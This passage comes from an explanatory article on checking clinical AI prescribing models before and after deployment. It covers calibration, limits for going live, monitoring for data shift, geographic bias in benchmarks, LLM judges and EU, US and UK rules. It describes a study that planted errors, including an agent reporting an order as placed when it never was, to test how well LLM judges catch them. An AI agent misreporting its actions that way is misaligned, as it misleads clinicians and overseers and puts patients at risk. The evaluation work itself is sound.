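If a is zero and the model gives a patient a 5% risk, the actual risk is 7.5% with a slope of 0.853 and 10.6% with a slope of 0.725. If doctors used the model to give a preventive drug to everyone with a risk above 10%, they would wrongly withhold it from the patient in the second case. The AUROC would not reveal this error, because the patients' ranking stays the same.

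The team also pooled the hospitals into four regions and moved models between those. The median AUROC was almost the same, at 0.804, but the median slope rose to 0.968. Someone who compared only the AUROCs would think that pooling had achieved nothing. (The regional models also had about three times as much training data, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.)

Poor calibration doesn't always change decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models at two German hospitals for several years. Their AUROCs stayed stable while calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the team found no significant loss of clinical benefit at the relevant thresholds. The hospital should therefore check calibration near the level of risk at which doctors would act. Even a model with perfect calibration and ranking can recommend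 a drug that isn't on the hospital's formulary.

### Setting limits for going live

Before the silent trial begins, a hospital should write down which results would stop it from going live with the model, because almost any result can look good enough after months of work.

The limit on harmful advice should apply to the highest plausible rate, not the observed one. If the hospital will tolerate at most 1%, it needs 300 cases with no harmful recommendations, about 475 with one, or about 630 with two. Stopping early is risky because a model that gives harmful advice 2% of the time has a 30% chance of giving none in 60 cases, but less than a 1% chance of giving none in 300.

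Any such limit needs a comparison with doctors, who also write harmful prescriptions. The blind review already provides one. Suppose that among 60 disagreements, the reviewers reject only the model's choice in 20 and only the doctor's in 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about one test in ten, so the hospital should collect more cases before concluding that the model is or isn't worse than its doctors.

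Schinkel, Reijers and van der Zaag (2026) have published a protocol that uses routinely collected data to assess the harm a tool for managing blood cultures could do to individual patients. The result informs the decision on whether to proceed with the tool. For prescribing, that decision needn't cover every condition at once. A model could go live for bladder infections and stay silent for sepsis until someone has fixed its sepsis default.

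### Monitoring without outcome labels

A model that passes its first check may be wrong six months later. For many clinical models, the hospital finds out late because deaths and complications are rare and take time to appear. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a way to detect changes in the data without waiting for outcomes. They used a model that predicts death within two weeks and the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in and around Toronto.

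Their detector doesn't compare patients directly, which would mean comparing 91 variables at once. It runs the model on a group of patients from the training period or site and on a new group, and compares the two sets of predictions. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are predictions for two patients from the first group, b and b′ are predictions for two patients from the second, and k measures how similar two predictions are. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, they are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is zero. A result well above zero indicates a shift.

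The detector flagged a shift when the team moved models from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. It also flagged a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. These changes lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The detector flagged nothing when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. The upgrade may have made little difference to predictions of death, but it could still matter a great deal to a model that recommends heart drugs.

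Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both kinds of hospital. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from models trained only on community hospitals. The team also tried transfer learning. They froze most of a trained model and retrained its last layer on data from the hospital where it would be used. When the original model came from the same type of hospital, this improved results at every hospital but one. That hospital did best when the team left one particular other hospital out of the training data.

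Subasri and colleagues also report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, updating the model whenever the detector found a shift raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. This is hard to believe, because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower. The German models' performance held steady through the same period. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint.

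### What such a monitor misses

This kind of detector monitors P(patient), because the model's predictions depend only on the patient's record. A new formulary or guideline changes P(drug | patient, site). Suppose hospital A switches its first choice from X to Y on a Monday. Tuesday's patients look just like Sunday's, so the model still gives X a probability of 80% and the detector finds no change. It might detect a change months later, when Y begins to appear in returning patients' lists of current medicines, but by then many patients will have had the wrong recommendation.

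Doctors' orders arrive within minutes, so anyone checking a prescribing model can detect this kind of change without waiting for patient outcomes. If the share of patients who get X drops from 80% to 10%, twenty orders are enough to show the drop. At the old rate, eight or fewer of twenty orders would be for X only about once in 10,000 samples.

Comparing the model's recommendations with doctors' prescriptions works well as long as the doctors choose independently. Once they see the model's advice, some will accept it out of habit, and the old drug will keep its share of prescriptions because the model keeps recommending it. A hospital can avoid this by asking doctors to enter their own choice before they see the model's advice for a small random sample of patients.

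The simplest safeguard is to require whoever changes the formulary, the guideline, a laboratory test or a pre-filled dose to tell the person responsible for the model, who then reruns the affected test cases before the change takes effect. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* similarly recommends combining measures that anticipate a shift with others that respond to one. It is unclear how many hospitals do anything like this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

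### Benchmarks and automated judges

Reviewing hundreds of cases by hand is slow, so a hospital may rely on a published benchmark or have another language model do the marking, but either can bring in a default from elsewhere.

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, with marking criteria written by doctors. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) used part of it to test Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives women in Mumbai information on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 questions and consistently scored low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

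The chatbot lost some marks for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers. Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it named low-mercury fish sold in Indian markets, such as rohu and katla, but the criteria required fish sold in the American market. Asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it said that public hospitals fit one free and that pharmacies charge about 150 to 300 rupees, but the criteria required American insurance rules and a price in dollars. That question, as Dey and colleagues quote it, named no country, so the American setting came only from the criteria.

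Dey and colleagues' other examples are less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicine. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The criteria required examples of drugs, including sertraline, a common antidepressant in many countries. Dey and colleagues object that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs without a consultation, which is reasonable, but a doctor in Mumbai might also think the answer fell short. They did not count how many marks the chatbot lost because of American assumptions and how many it deserved to lose.

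A translated benchmark still reflects medical practice in the country it came from. Bui and colleagues describe two benchmarks that translate a Spanish medical exam into other languages and treat the Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language. A French hospital that used one would partly be measuring how closely its model agreed with Spanish doctors. A hospital is safer writing its own answers from its own guidelines and using the public benchmark only to look for general weaknesses. Dey and colleagues suggest keeping HealthBench and adding dated, region-specific criteria.

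Automated judges have different blind spots. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took records of AI agents correctly completing tasks in a simulated hospital system, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering a replacement dose. Ghafouri then made 416 copies, each with one planted error, and showed them to six language models acting as judges. When the judges had the full record of what the agent did, they caught these shares of the errors on average:

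| Planted error | Caught by the judges | Caught by the benchmark's own grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% |
| Order reported as placed but never placed | 80% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% | 100% |
| Laboratory value misreported | 49% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 0% |

The benchmark's grader passed all 38 cases in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it examined only the answers and orders. The judges flagged 95% of these cases, but subtracting the rate at which they flagged correct versions of the same cases leaves a score of no higher than 0.74. This implies false alarms on at least a fifth of the correct versions. On the same measure, the judges scored at least 0.83 for doses and units.

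In the surgical antibiotic test, the model got every dose right but missed a step, leaving out a second dose. A hospital could use an automated judge to screen for wrong doses and units, and have pharmacists concentrate on what the advice omits. The judge needs the patient's record as well as the recommendation. With only the final answer, Ghafouri's judges flagged 56% of the correct cases and couldn't distinguish them from the faulty ones. Adding simple rules, such as "no potassium order without a recent potassium result", helped a great deal. A majority vote of the judges combined with a rule-based checker caught 97% of all errors.

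None of the planted errors involved a drug that is right in one country and wrong in another. A language model judging such cases probably has the same American default as the model it is judging, so it could approve the advice the hospital is trying to catch.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement to fit a model to its setting. Under Article 10(4), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use it, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. A model trained only on Boston prescriptions and sold for use in Lisbon would seem to fall short of this requirement.

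But the article regulates the developer's data and doesn't require anyone to test the model at each hospital. A developer that describes the intended setting as "European hospitals" could perhaps comply without any records from Lisbon. A hospital can still use the article in negotiations to ask which data represent its own country and type of hospital.

A 2026 amendment postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Software that recommends treatment for individual patients will usually count as a medical device, so the later date probably applies to prescribing models. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the amendment ended a long debate by keeping such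 devices under the Act's high-risk rules.

That may not last, because the EU is also revising its medical device law. Germany's association of technical inspection companies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026.

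In the United States, software that meets the legal definition of a medical device faces further oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that, even before a silent trial, the ethics board must decide whether the tool meets the definition and must see an assessment of bias across groups of patients.

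Authorization by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a poor substitute for a local check. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial.

British rules put more of the work on the hospital. DCB0160, a safety standard for NHS organisations that introduce health software, requires them to assess the clinical risks and set out their reasoning in a document called a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that first ran an X-ray tool without showing its output to radiologists. Local governance teams could approve this as a service evaluation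 because it didn't affect anyone's care. The team then used the results to configure the tool and prepare the safety case. A trust could do the same with a prescribing model, and add its list of local differences and the blind reviewers' verdicts to the safety case.

There are no formal guidelines for running a silent trial, in Britain or anywhere else. The team that reviewed the 75 trials is working on some. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that silent trials should be mandatory when adopting AI tools in medicine.
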